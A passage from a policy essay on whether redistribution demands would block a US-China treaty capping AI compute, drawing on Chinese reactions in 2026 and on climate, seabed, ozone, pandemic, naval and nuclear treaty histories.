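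Listeners have a reason to discount a warning when the speaker has a commercial interest in it, though the warning may still be true. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more dangerous than it is. If Beijing believes this, it will value the treaty's safety gain less and demand a larger share.

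Only one of these critics, an engineer rather than an official, raised distributive justice in the usual sense. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a post that the most advanced AI should reach everyone openly and cheaply, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the post went viral. According to Hsiao, Xi Jinping made a related offer that weekend at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, proposing a Chinese-led network of open-source AI for developing countries. The offer may help those countries, but it also lets Beijing champion fairness without accepting any limit on its own AI.

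China's clearest terms came before the essay, in a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. CCTV asked the United States to separate real security threats from technological competition, and to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. Neither condition is a demand for more compute. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already largely meets the second condition, because its licensing system restricts American models and exempts Chinese open ones. But the essay went against the first by combining a call for safety with a plan to widen America's lead.

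If these were Beijing's real terms, they would require much smaller concessions than equal quotas. But they may have been an opening position. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Communist Party privately fears American companies more than its own, because commercial pressure could lead the American companies to release something uncontrollable. If so, Beijing values a treaty more than its officials admit. Singer expects that Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

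### The summit and its aftermath

Trump hosted Xi in Washington later in September. Two days before the summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on its worst dangers was possible. The outcome roughly matched this forecast. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders launched a regular dialogue on AI but left their technological competition unresolved.

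Both sides gain from an incident channel because each hears quickly about a rogue system, and neither has to give up chips or accept second place. The summit therefore shows that the two governments can cooperate when they do not have to agree on how to divide compute, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they had to.

Even this limited cooperation was uncertain by December. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting when Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen in November.

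Kanchwala reported on a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese experts rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He objects to losing the benefits of AI, but he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are among the systems that advocates of a cap fear most.

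Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He also objected to describing AI as an uncontrollable natural force. He called it an engineering system that people build, and cited civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Yet he wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, and urged the two governments to agree on which incidents count. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set.

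None of the three speaks for the Chinese government, and none is reported to have asked for a larger share of compute. They disagree with Amodei mostly about how broad the restrictions should be and whose evidence should justify them. That leaves more room for agreement than if they flatly denied the danger, though agreement would probably come on rules for particular systems before a cap on all large training runs.

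### Permanent second place

China may still demand parity if a treaty would lock in its position. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. The paper concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop that threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

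A state may tolerate being behind for some years and still refuse to promise that it will stay behind permanently. Japan, for example, eventually rejected the treaties that limited it to a smaller navy between the world wars. Such a refusal may come from fear of what a stronger rival could do, or from the hope of winning, rather than from a sense of unfairness. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and Beijing has good reason to describe all of them as a demand for equality.

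Threatening to throttle B would help if B would otherwise prefer the race even to an equal place in a treaty, perhaps because it expects to overtake A. It would not help if A refuses to share first place, and Trump's remarks suggest that this was at least part of the problem in 2026. With the original numbers, throttling might lower B's outside option from 45 to 35, but if B insists on parity with A, which needs 50, the minimums still total 102. The deal becomes possible if A is slightly more afraid and values safety at 21 units instead of 20. A would then accept 49, and two shares of 49 plus the others' 2 would total exactly 100.

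How much pressure the United States could apply is also uncertain. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic in December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Both may be right, since the most effective measure available could still be insufficient. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between making deals with China over these controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. That gives Beijing a reason to wait, because it cannot tell how bad its position would be without a treaty.

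In a November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel and again supported coordination with China, but "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei did not offer to trade the controls, so the pressure would continue after China had agreed to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib's approach gives Beijing more reason to sign, because signing would end the threat.

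How much the United States would have to give up for parity depends on what China counts as equality. alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that neither power will accept a subordinate place and that any deal to stop would therefore set the same ceiling on capabilities for both. A limit on the compute used in each training run would come close to this without taking chips from the United States. But China would still have far fewer chips than the United States for running its models, and export controls could keep it that way.

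Equal limits on growth would go further. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate limits on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may build. Suppose A started with 72 units of compute and B with 10, and equal limits let each add 10 units a year. After four years, A would have 112 and B 50. A would still be 62 units ahead, but the ratio would have fallen from about seven to one to little more than two to one. This would let Washington tell voters that it had kept its lead without Beijing having to say that it had accepted second place for good.

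China might also accept having less compute than America if it still felt secure. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Chinese strategists use the idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each nuclear power remaining vulnerable to the other. A state that thinks this way can accept a smaller arsenal as long as it can still retaliate. For AI, China would need confidence that America's larger stock of compute could not produce a system able to disarm it. Wagman's proposal might help provide that confidence. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI taking over a growing share of AI research, and both would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. This would stop the leader from using its extra chips in the way its rival fears most, without redistributing any chips.

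## Whether demands for redistribution make treaties fail

Posner and Weisbach predict that states will reject a treaty that requires them to redistribute wealth. Governments have demanded redistribution in negotiations over the climate, the deep seabed, the ozone layer and pandemics, with very different results. A government that refuses a treaty may dislike several parts of the draft, so what it did after the terms changed is better evidence than the refusal alone of whether redistribution was the obstacle. If redistribution kept a state out, the state should have joined once negotiators removed that requirement.

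### The climate treaties

The UN climate convention of 1992 put industrialised countries in one group and 129 developing countries, including China, India and Brazil, in another. In 1995 its members agreed in Berlin to negotiate binding emission limits for the first group and to add no new commitments for the second. Developing countries had demanded this division because rich countries had caused most of the problem and still emitted far more per person.

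In July 1997, five months before the final conference in Kyoto, the U.S. Senate resolved in *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, that the United States should not sign certain kinds of agreement. These were any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and any that bound industrialised countries to new limits without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries over the same period. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against.

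The Kyoto Protocol nevertheless set emissions limits only for industrialised countries, including a 7% cut for the United States. The Clinton administration signed it but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, would not send it to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments. Developing countries did not make them, and George W. Bush abandoned the protocol in 2001.

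The Heritage Foundation's advocacy paper *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* says that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the protocol violated the resolution. That only partly explains the role of redistribution. The resolution set two separate conditions, so a protocol that bound China and India could still have failed for raising American energy prices. The senators also objected that exempting developing countries would make the treaty ineffective, because they expected those countries' emissions to overtake the rich countries' as early as 2015. This objection was as much about the climate as about fairness. The exemption was still a real cause of the refusal, and it gave senators who disagreed about climate policy something they could all vote against.

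The resolution, however, left room for a treaty under which developing countries did less than rich ones, as long as they made new commitments. It called for them to "limit or reduce" their emissions, which would have allowed China's to keep growing, but more slowly.

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, most developing countries wanted another round of binding cuts for rich countries under the Kyoto Protocol. The United States wanted an agreement that covered China and let outsiders check Chinese emissions. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote a short accord under which each country would name its own target. Rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. A few governments, including those of Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, then blocked the accord's formal adoption, partly because a small group had written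 it in private. Disputes over distribution were central to this failure, but so were disputes over verification and procedure. The United States supported the accord even though it promised money to poorer countries.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended the same approach to all countries. Each government writes its own pledge and renews it every five years, but the treaty does not require the government to meet it. Nearly every state joined. Barack Obama could accept the agreement without a Senate vote because it imposed no binding emission limits.

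Dropping the binding shares did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement. Donald Trump withdrew in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month, he also ordered the country out of the 1992 convention. Trump had complained in 2017 that Paris let other countries gain at America's expense, although each country had chosen its own target. Redistribution can hardly be the whole explanation for a refusal that continued without binding shares. Trump also doubts that climate change is a serious danger and wants to produce more oil and gas, so a different division of the burden would probably not have satisfied him.

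Paris did gain participation partly by accepting weaker commitments. If governments kept all the pledges they had made by 2025, the world would still warm by more than 2°C, which the agreement was meant to prevent. But Kyoto's commitments were weaker than they looked, because Canada left when it was about to miss its target and the countries bound by the second round of targets produced only about a seventh of world emissions. A 20% cut by those countries would lower the world total by less than 3%, so a 4% cut by every country would achieve more.

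Self-set pledges would not work for a compute ceiling. An emissions cut that is half as large as it should be still reduces warming, but a country that sets its own ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP may build the system that a treaty ceiling of 10²⁴ was supposed to prevent. Self-set pledges might work for the money that rich members give to poor ones.

### The deep seabed

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention required much more direct redistribution. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* explains that Part XI treated the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind. States had to share the financial benefits of activities there and the technology. Private mining companies would have had to transfer their technology to developing countries and to the Enterprise, a mining company that a new international authority would run. Part XI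 also limited seabed production, which would have protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

Ronald Reagan refused to sign because of Part XI. Most other industrialised states signed, according to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, but nearly all of them held back from ratifying. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications needed to take effect, almost entirely from developing countries. It was about to create a system for sharing mining proceeds without the countries whose companies could do the mining.

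The American complaint was about control as well as money. The United States had no guaranteed seat on the authority's council, and a later conference could have changed the mining rules without its consent. Removing only the payments would therefore have left part of the objection in place.

A further agreement in 1994 dealt with both parts. It dropped the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits, and it guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions (United Nations, *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994). Germany, France, Japan, China, Russia and Britain all joined the convention between 1994 and 1997. The UN's status record, *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, lists 153 parties.

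The dispute over seabed mining is the best historical evidence for Posner and Weisbach's prediction. Industrialised states stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention while its redistributive terms stood, and joined soon after negotiators removed or softened them. But by then the mining boom expected in the 1970s had not arrived, so developing countries were giving up revenue they no longer expected soon, and the end of the Cold War had made compromise easier. Redistribution and control over the seabed authority were probably the main causes of the original refusal, but the later agreement might have been much harder to reach if seabed mining had already been producing billions of dollars.

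The United States still did not join. Clinton sent the revised convention to the Senate, where a committee later approved it twice, but the full Senate never voted on it. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* lists provisions that critics still opposed, including possible aid for countries whose mineral exports suffer and a duty to cooperate in promoting technology transfer. These provisions are much weaker than the original terms. Either some senators would accept no redistribution at all, or they disliked giving an international body authority over the seabed and would have refused whatever the redistribution terms.

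The United States also has little reason to accept even a small obligation under the Law of the Sea Convention, because it can get most of what it wants without joining. Its navy can use the oceans under customary law, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under American law. A compute cap is different because the United States could not protect itself from a Chinese AI system by keeping its own rules.

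### Ozone and the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol is the main counterexample to the claim that redistribution makes treaties fail. The first version, signed in 1987, required countries to reduce their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. They also received a vague promise of technology and subsidies.

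China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol on the terms they were offered. Pfluger (2010) reports in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that they wanted industrialised countries to pay all the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs, and India argued that those who had caused the problem should solve it. India also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

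China and India used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs at the time, but they had 35% of its population and rapidly growing demand for refrigerators, so their later CFC use could cancel out the Montreal Protocol's cuts. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four had obeyed the protocol.

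The members met their main demand in London in June 1990. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that they created a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund would pay "all agreed incremental costs", which meant the extra cost of switching to substitutes, less any savings. The Chinese and Indian representatives said they would recommend the new text to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

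The protocol also required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and to stop exporting to them starting in 1993, with restrictions on products made with the chemicals to follow. Pfluger concludes that the payments worked because they came with these sanctions. China saw an opportunity to modernise its export industries. India remained reluctant but joined because this was the best way to get the money and avoid the sanctions.

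### Justice or a side payment

The Multilateral Fund fits the definition of a side payment very closely. Its size depended on who joined, and it covered only developing countries' costs of compliance, not compensation for past damage or a general share of the benefits of a healthy ozone layer. Under the London text, the fund also did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems, and one major contributor asked that nobody treat it as a precedent. Governments accepting a general duty to pay for the damage they had caused would not have limited the fund so carefully.

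Even so, ideas about justice influenced who paid and who decided. Several rich countries said they were paying because polluters should pay. Contributions followed the UN's budget scale, which is based largely on ability to pay, and no country paid more than a quarter of the total. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries ran the fund, and a contested decision needed a majority of each group. Pfluger thinks recognising these ideas helped governments defend the money to citizens who would have resented charity or foreign control.

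Paying a state to participate can also be what justice requires. Broome proposes compensating the people who have to stop causing harm, but in the ozone case the countries that had caused most of the harm compensated those that had caused little. The need to get states to join explains why the rich countries paid, but it explains why they shared control of the fund equally only if China and India would otherwise have refused to join.

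International Paretianism is consistent with all of this, because the rich countries gained far more from an intact ozone layer than they paid. The United States contributed about $13.3 million a year. The case doesn't refute Posner and Weisbach's principle, but it counts against their advice to keep redistribution out of the talks. The 1987 text offered too little money to bring in two countries that the protocol would eventually need, and the members got them to join by paying more.

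Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy this success. Manufacturers soon found affordable substitutes, and consumers did not care which chemical cooled their food. Every country eventually had to stop using the chemicals, so negotiators did not have to decide each country's permanent share. A climate treaty has none of these advantages, because it affects how people heat their homes and travel and leaves a limited amount of emissions to divide among countries.

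### The pandemic agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its main distributive question to a later annex. The annex is to govern how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they get back when companies use these to make vaccines, tests and medicines. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex.

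The dispute predates the agreement. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members settled it for influenza in 2011 with a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts to supply vaccines or other help. Developing countries now want similarly binding contracts for all pathogens with pandemic potential. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 talks asked for them.

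The European Union and other industrialised countries resisted a blanket requirement. According to Buder (2026), *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, they argued that contracts applying in full from the earliest stages of research would slow that research and burden small companies. Scientists and companies might then get their samples elsewhere. The African countries proposed that provider countries always keep control of samples and raw data, and that users accept binding terms before getting access. The EU proposed linking existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access.

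By July 2026 both proposals included binding contracts, a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and a code that would let countries trace how others used their samples. They differed on who would control the data and when a user's obligation to share benefits would begin. This dispute is narrower than one over whether rich countries should share anything, but it has held up the agreement. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that an EU negotiator warned in September that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement.

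The annex remained unfinished in late 2026. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds of talks since July 2025 had not produced an agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair described considerable progress in November. Members planned further rounds for January, February and March. They had missed their original deadline of May 2026, and the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

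Demands for redistribution have clearly delayed this treaty, but developing countries are not the only cause of the delay. They control samples and data that companies in rich countries need, so they are partly asking for something in return for what they supply. At the November talks, Algeria said on behalf of the African countries that access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits were "two inseparable pillars", and Indonesia, speaking for a wider group of mostly developing countries, said that no country wanted its response to depend on charity (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The delay could end if rich countries met these demands or if developing countries asked for less.

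The order of the negotiations made the delay more harmful. Members separated the distributive question from the main agreement, as people who want a simple safety treaty often recommend, but then kept the main agreement from taking effect until they had settled that question. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, was already in force in 1989, so its members could begin reducing CFCs while they argued about the fund.

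### Whether fairness claims are negotiable

Posner and Weisbach worry that moral claims have no natural limit, so a country that thinks it has been wronged may reject any feasible offer. This is less of a danger if governments choose principles of fairness based on what they would gain. Lange, Löschel and colleagues tested whether governments do this in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*. They estimated what different principles would cost the main parties, then surveyed people involved in climate policy in 2004 about which ones those parties supported. They contacted 1,695 people, and 230 responded.

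The answers mostly matched the cost estimates. About 53% of respondents thought the most important principle for the United States was equal percentage cuts from current emissions, which favours countries that already emit a great deal. For developing countries, the most common answer was equal emissions per person, at about 38%, and 79% thought these countries strongly supported exempting the poor. The European Union was a partial exception, because 53% thought it strongly supported exemptions for poor countries even though these would raise its costs, but the exemptions would have cost the United States and Russia much more.

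Lange and colleagues also model how such arguments might change a bargain. Suppose A and B are dividing a surplus, A has a fraction α of the bargaining power, and a principle of fairness would give A a fraction σ. If Λ measures how strongly the parties invoke the principle, A's share s satisfies

α/s + Λ(σ − s) = (1 − α)/(1 − s) + Λ(s − σ)

If no one appeals to fairness, A's share equals its bargaining power. If A has 70% of the power and the principle calls for equal shares, A gets about 64% when Λ is 1 and about 56% when Λ is 5. The model assumes that fairness arguments have this influence, which the survey does not measure. But the model does show how a fairness argument could matter even if everyone who used it were selfish.

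The survey measured reputations and had a low response rate, so it is weak evidence of what governments believed. A later version of the study, *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (2009), also found that respondents were more likely to give favourable reasons for their own region's position. People may sincerely believe in principles that benefit them. Still, a government that uses fairness to get a better deal should be willing to stop when the deal is good enough, as India apparently was in London. The findings also suggest that redistribution is not the only moral demand in negotiations, since basing cuts on current emissions is a principle of fairness too.

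Voters might make governments less flexible. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published an experiment in 2013 in which 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany judged imaginary climate agreements with varying terms. Cost had the largest effect on support, and people preferred cheaper agreements. They also preferred agreements that divided costs by well-known principles of fairness, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets.

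This result challenges Posner and Weisbach's assumption that moral arguments can make poor countries refuse a treaty but can't make rich countries more generous. Voters in four rich democracies responded to fairness. They also cared about how many countries took part, which fits the senators' complaint about Kyoto. But the experiment cost the respondents nothing, and people may be less generous when a real treaty raises their bills. We also can't predict from it how the Chinese government would respond.

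In an experiment published by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in 2011, six players had €40 each in real money and ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If they fell short, they faced a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. In the unequal groups, the first three rounds took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the others, leaving half the group with €28 each and half with €40. For everyone to finish with €20, the richer players then had to contribute €20 each and the poorer ones €8.

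Without communication, five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. When players could announce non-binding pledges, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. In the successful unequal groups, the richer players generally reduced the inequality by contributing more. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between five and two could easily be due to chance. The results still suggest that redistribution can help a group avoid a shared disaster, particularly if the rich signal early that they will contribute more.

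The players could not leave the game or threaten one another, and none was indispensable. The game is therefore a worse model of a compute cap's start than of its later stage, when the United States and China would need other countries' cooperation.

### What a compute treaty could copy

The Montreal Protocol's sequence would suit a compute cap well. By 1990 its 60 members accounted for over 90% of the production and use of the controlled chemicals, so they could achieve a great deal before China and India joined. The United States and China could likewise adopt a ceiling first, then pay other countries to join before those countries could build dangerous systems. A pandemic-style treaty, which binds nobody until everyone has agreed on the benefits, would let the AI race continue in the meantime.

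Acting first creates a problem of trust, because the leaders may not make the payments once they have the cap they wanted. Under the London text, a developing country could report that it was unable to comply because the money or technology had not arrived, and the other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the matter. A compute treaty could not safely excuse a country from the cap for this reason, but it could suspend the leaders' right to approve exceptions for themselves until they had paid.

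A per-run ceiling is also more like the phase-out of CFCs than a climate budget, because nobody has to calculate national shares. But the end of CFCs left no country with a privileged stock to keep using, whereas a ceiling on new training runs would leave the leaders with their existing models.

The incremental cost of a compute cap would be harder to calculate. An engineer can estimate what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory, but nobody can say what Indonesia would lose by promising never to train a frontier model, because that depends on what such models will be able to do and whether Indonesia would ever have built one. A fund could pay for inspections and access to models below the cap, since both have prices. If it tried to pay for everything a country might have achieved, it would invite the unlimited claims that Posner and Weisbach fear.

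Exemptions would weaken a cap more than payments would, and they seem more likely to keep the United States from consenting. China counted as a developing country under Kyoto, received extra time under Montreal, and belongs to the group demanding equity in the pandemic talks. Giving China extra time in a compute treaty would repeat what the senators rejected in 1997, when they insisted that developing countries accept commitments in the same period as developed ones. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 can block it. An agreement that a president accepts alone, as Obama accepted Paris, avoids that vote but leaves the next president free to withdraw.

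The Byrd-Hagel resolution did not mention payments to poor countries, and the United States contributed a quarter of the first ozone fund. But Trump's complaints about the Paris Agreement included the money American taxpayers were expected to contribute, so payments are not always acceptable. Even so, a modest fund for countries such as Kenya would probably be easier to defend in Washington than a later deadline for China.

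## Whether unequal treaties last

A modest fund might persuade Kenya to sign a compute treaty, but the treaty also has to keep its members for as long as the danger lasts. Advocates of fair terms often predict that states will tolerate an unjust division only while they are weak or frightened, and will leave once they can. Two security treaties help to test this prediction, because both openly gave some members worse terms than others. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's battle fleet to three-fifths the size of America's, and it ended within fifteen years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, yet almost every country still belongs to it.

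### Three-fifths of a fleet

When the Washington Conference opened in November 1921, the United States and Japan were still carrying out naval building programmes begun during the First World War, and Britain was trying to match them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the powers build no capital ships (mainly battleships) for ten years and scrap the ones under construction. He also proposed fixing the total tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3.

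According to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), the Japanese delegation put existing American, British and Japanese naval strength at 100, 147 and 70.5. By that count, the treaty ratio weakened both Britain and Japan relative to the United States. Britain accepted it because it expected to come third in an unlimited naval race.

Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own bases. The US Navy's calculations were much the same, so the American delegation wanted Japan at 60%. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted the lower figure over vigorous protests from his officers. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and had to protect its finances.

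Kato also obtained a ban on further fortification of many Pacific islands, which the U.S. Naval Institute describes as his remedy for the low ratio. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Without those bases, the American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan, so Japan was dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. A compute treaty could make a similar trade by letting the United States keep more chips while restricting how it uses them.

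Kato's bargain satisfied the government more than it did the navy. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace strong and growing opposition during the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff, which drew up war plans. The dispute became public in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships. Japan was allowed about 70% of the American tonnage in these classes overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Opponents accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November.

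On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all its members. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the note delivered with the notice, Hirosi Saito said his government wanted to end the ratio system and considered it "inadmissible" to keep the treaty in force. *Full Security*, a New Zealand press report, quotes a Japanese appeal to "the essential fairness of our claims" and Saito's offer to discard half the Japanese navy if the three powers accepted the same maximum. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that senior naval officers joyfully sent the news to their squadrons and bases.

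In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty and that disarmament must rest on voluntary agreement. But the American position, printed alongside the Japanese notice in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), was that nations should have equal security rather than equal armaments.

### Why Japan left

The Japanese government gave inequality as its reason for leaving the naval treaty, but that reason also suited its plans in China. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and expected the United States to oppose further expansion, so a ratio that made it hard for either navy to win a war across the Pacific became much less attractive. Equal fleets would also have made Japan more secure than the other two powers, because the United States had two coasts to defend and Britain had an empire. The survey by Lange and colleagues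 found that parties to climate talks similarly used fairness arguments that suited their interests.

Domestic politics is another explanation. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the navy was rational to oppose arms control, because by the mid-1930s the limits endangered national security as the navy saw it. Civilian leaders should have put diplomacy first, but flaws in civil-military relations dating from the late nineteenth century gave the navy too much influence. In a book on the subject, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile to Japan.

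These explanations don't rule out a real sense of injustice, and we can't know whether Japan would have stayed in 1934 if the ratios had been equal. But France had accepted only about a third of the American tonnage, and Japan, with three-fifths, was the one that gave notice, so an unequal share was not enough to make a member end the treaty. The ratio probably shortened the treaty's life somewhat by giving its opponents a simple grievance to repeat for twelve years. Still, Japan's expansion in China would have strained any limit that left the United States strong enough to resist it.

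### Two classes of nuclear state

The inequality in the NPT is greater than the one Japan rejected, and the treaty has no end date. Only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise to accept inspections and never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. A compute treaty that let companies keep models trained before a certain date would draw a similar line between states.

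India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, then defended the tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India also had an obvious security motive, because it had lost a war to China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb two years later. In 2008, nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual restrictions, which gave it access to foreign reactors and fuel without requiring it to give up its weapons. A government considering whether to reject a compute cap could find that precedent encouraging.

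The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 some non-aligned states wanted further fixed terms, so that they could make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. The members instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, in a package that included stronger reviews and a list of disarmament goals. States without nuclear weapons kept the disarmament promise, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to honour it.

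Frustration with those powers contributed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It took effect in 2021 and forbids all its members to have nuclear weapons. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Its supporters have also stayed in the NPT, so they have protested by adding a treaty with equal terms rather than by leaving the older one.

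### The 2026 review

NPT members review the treaty roughly every five years, and the conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward for adoption, because he saw no consensus. An important reason for the lack of consensus was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites.

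Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and the United States had done so in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that each of the three reviews deadlocked over a single regional issue. If so, they are weak evidence that unequal terms are destroying the treaty, because states without nuclear weapons did not walk out over disarmament and two of the three failures followed objections from a nuclear power.

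But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found splits in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Iran's complaint was also partly about fairness, because two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, had bombed sites that Iran, a member, had opened to inspectors. If inspected states are no safer from attack than others, they have less reason to admit inspectors. Viet had warned before the conference that another failure could make the NPT lose its credibility, and afterwards called the result "disastrous for this regime". Even so, members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the meeting.

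### Why so few have left

About 190 states belong to the NPT. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003. This record is impressive, but it somewhat overstates the treaty's durability. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted nuclear weapons and were able to build them, so three of the states most likely to break the treaty were never bound by it. The low number of withdrawals mostly shows that the states that did join could tolerate the terms.

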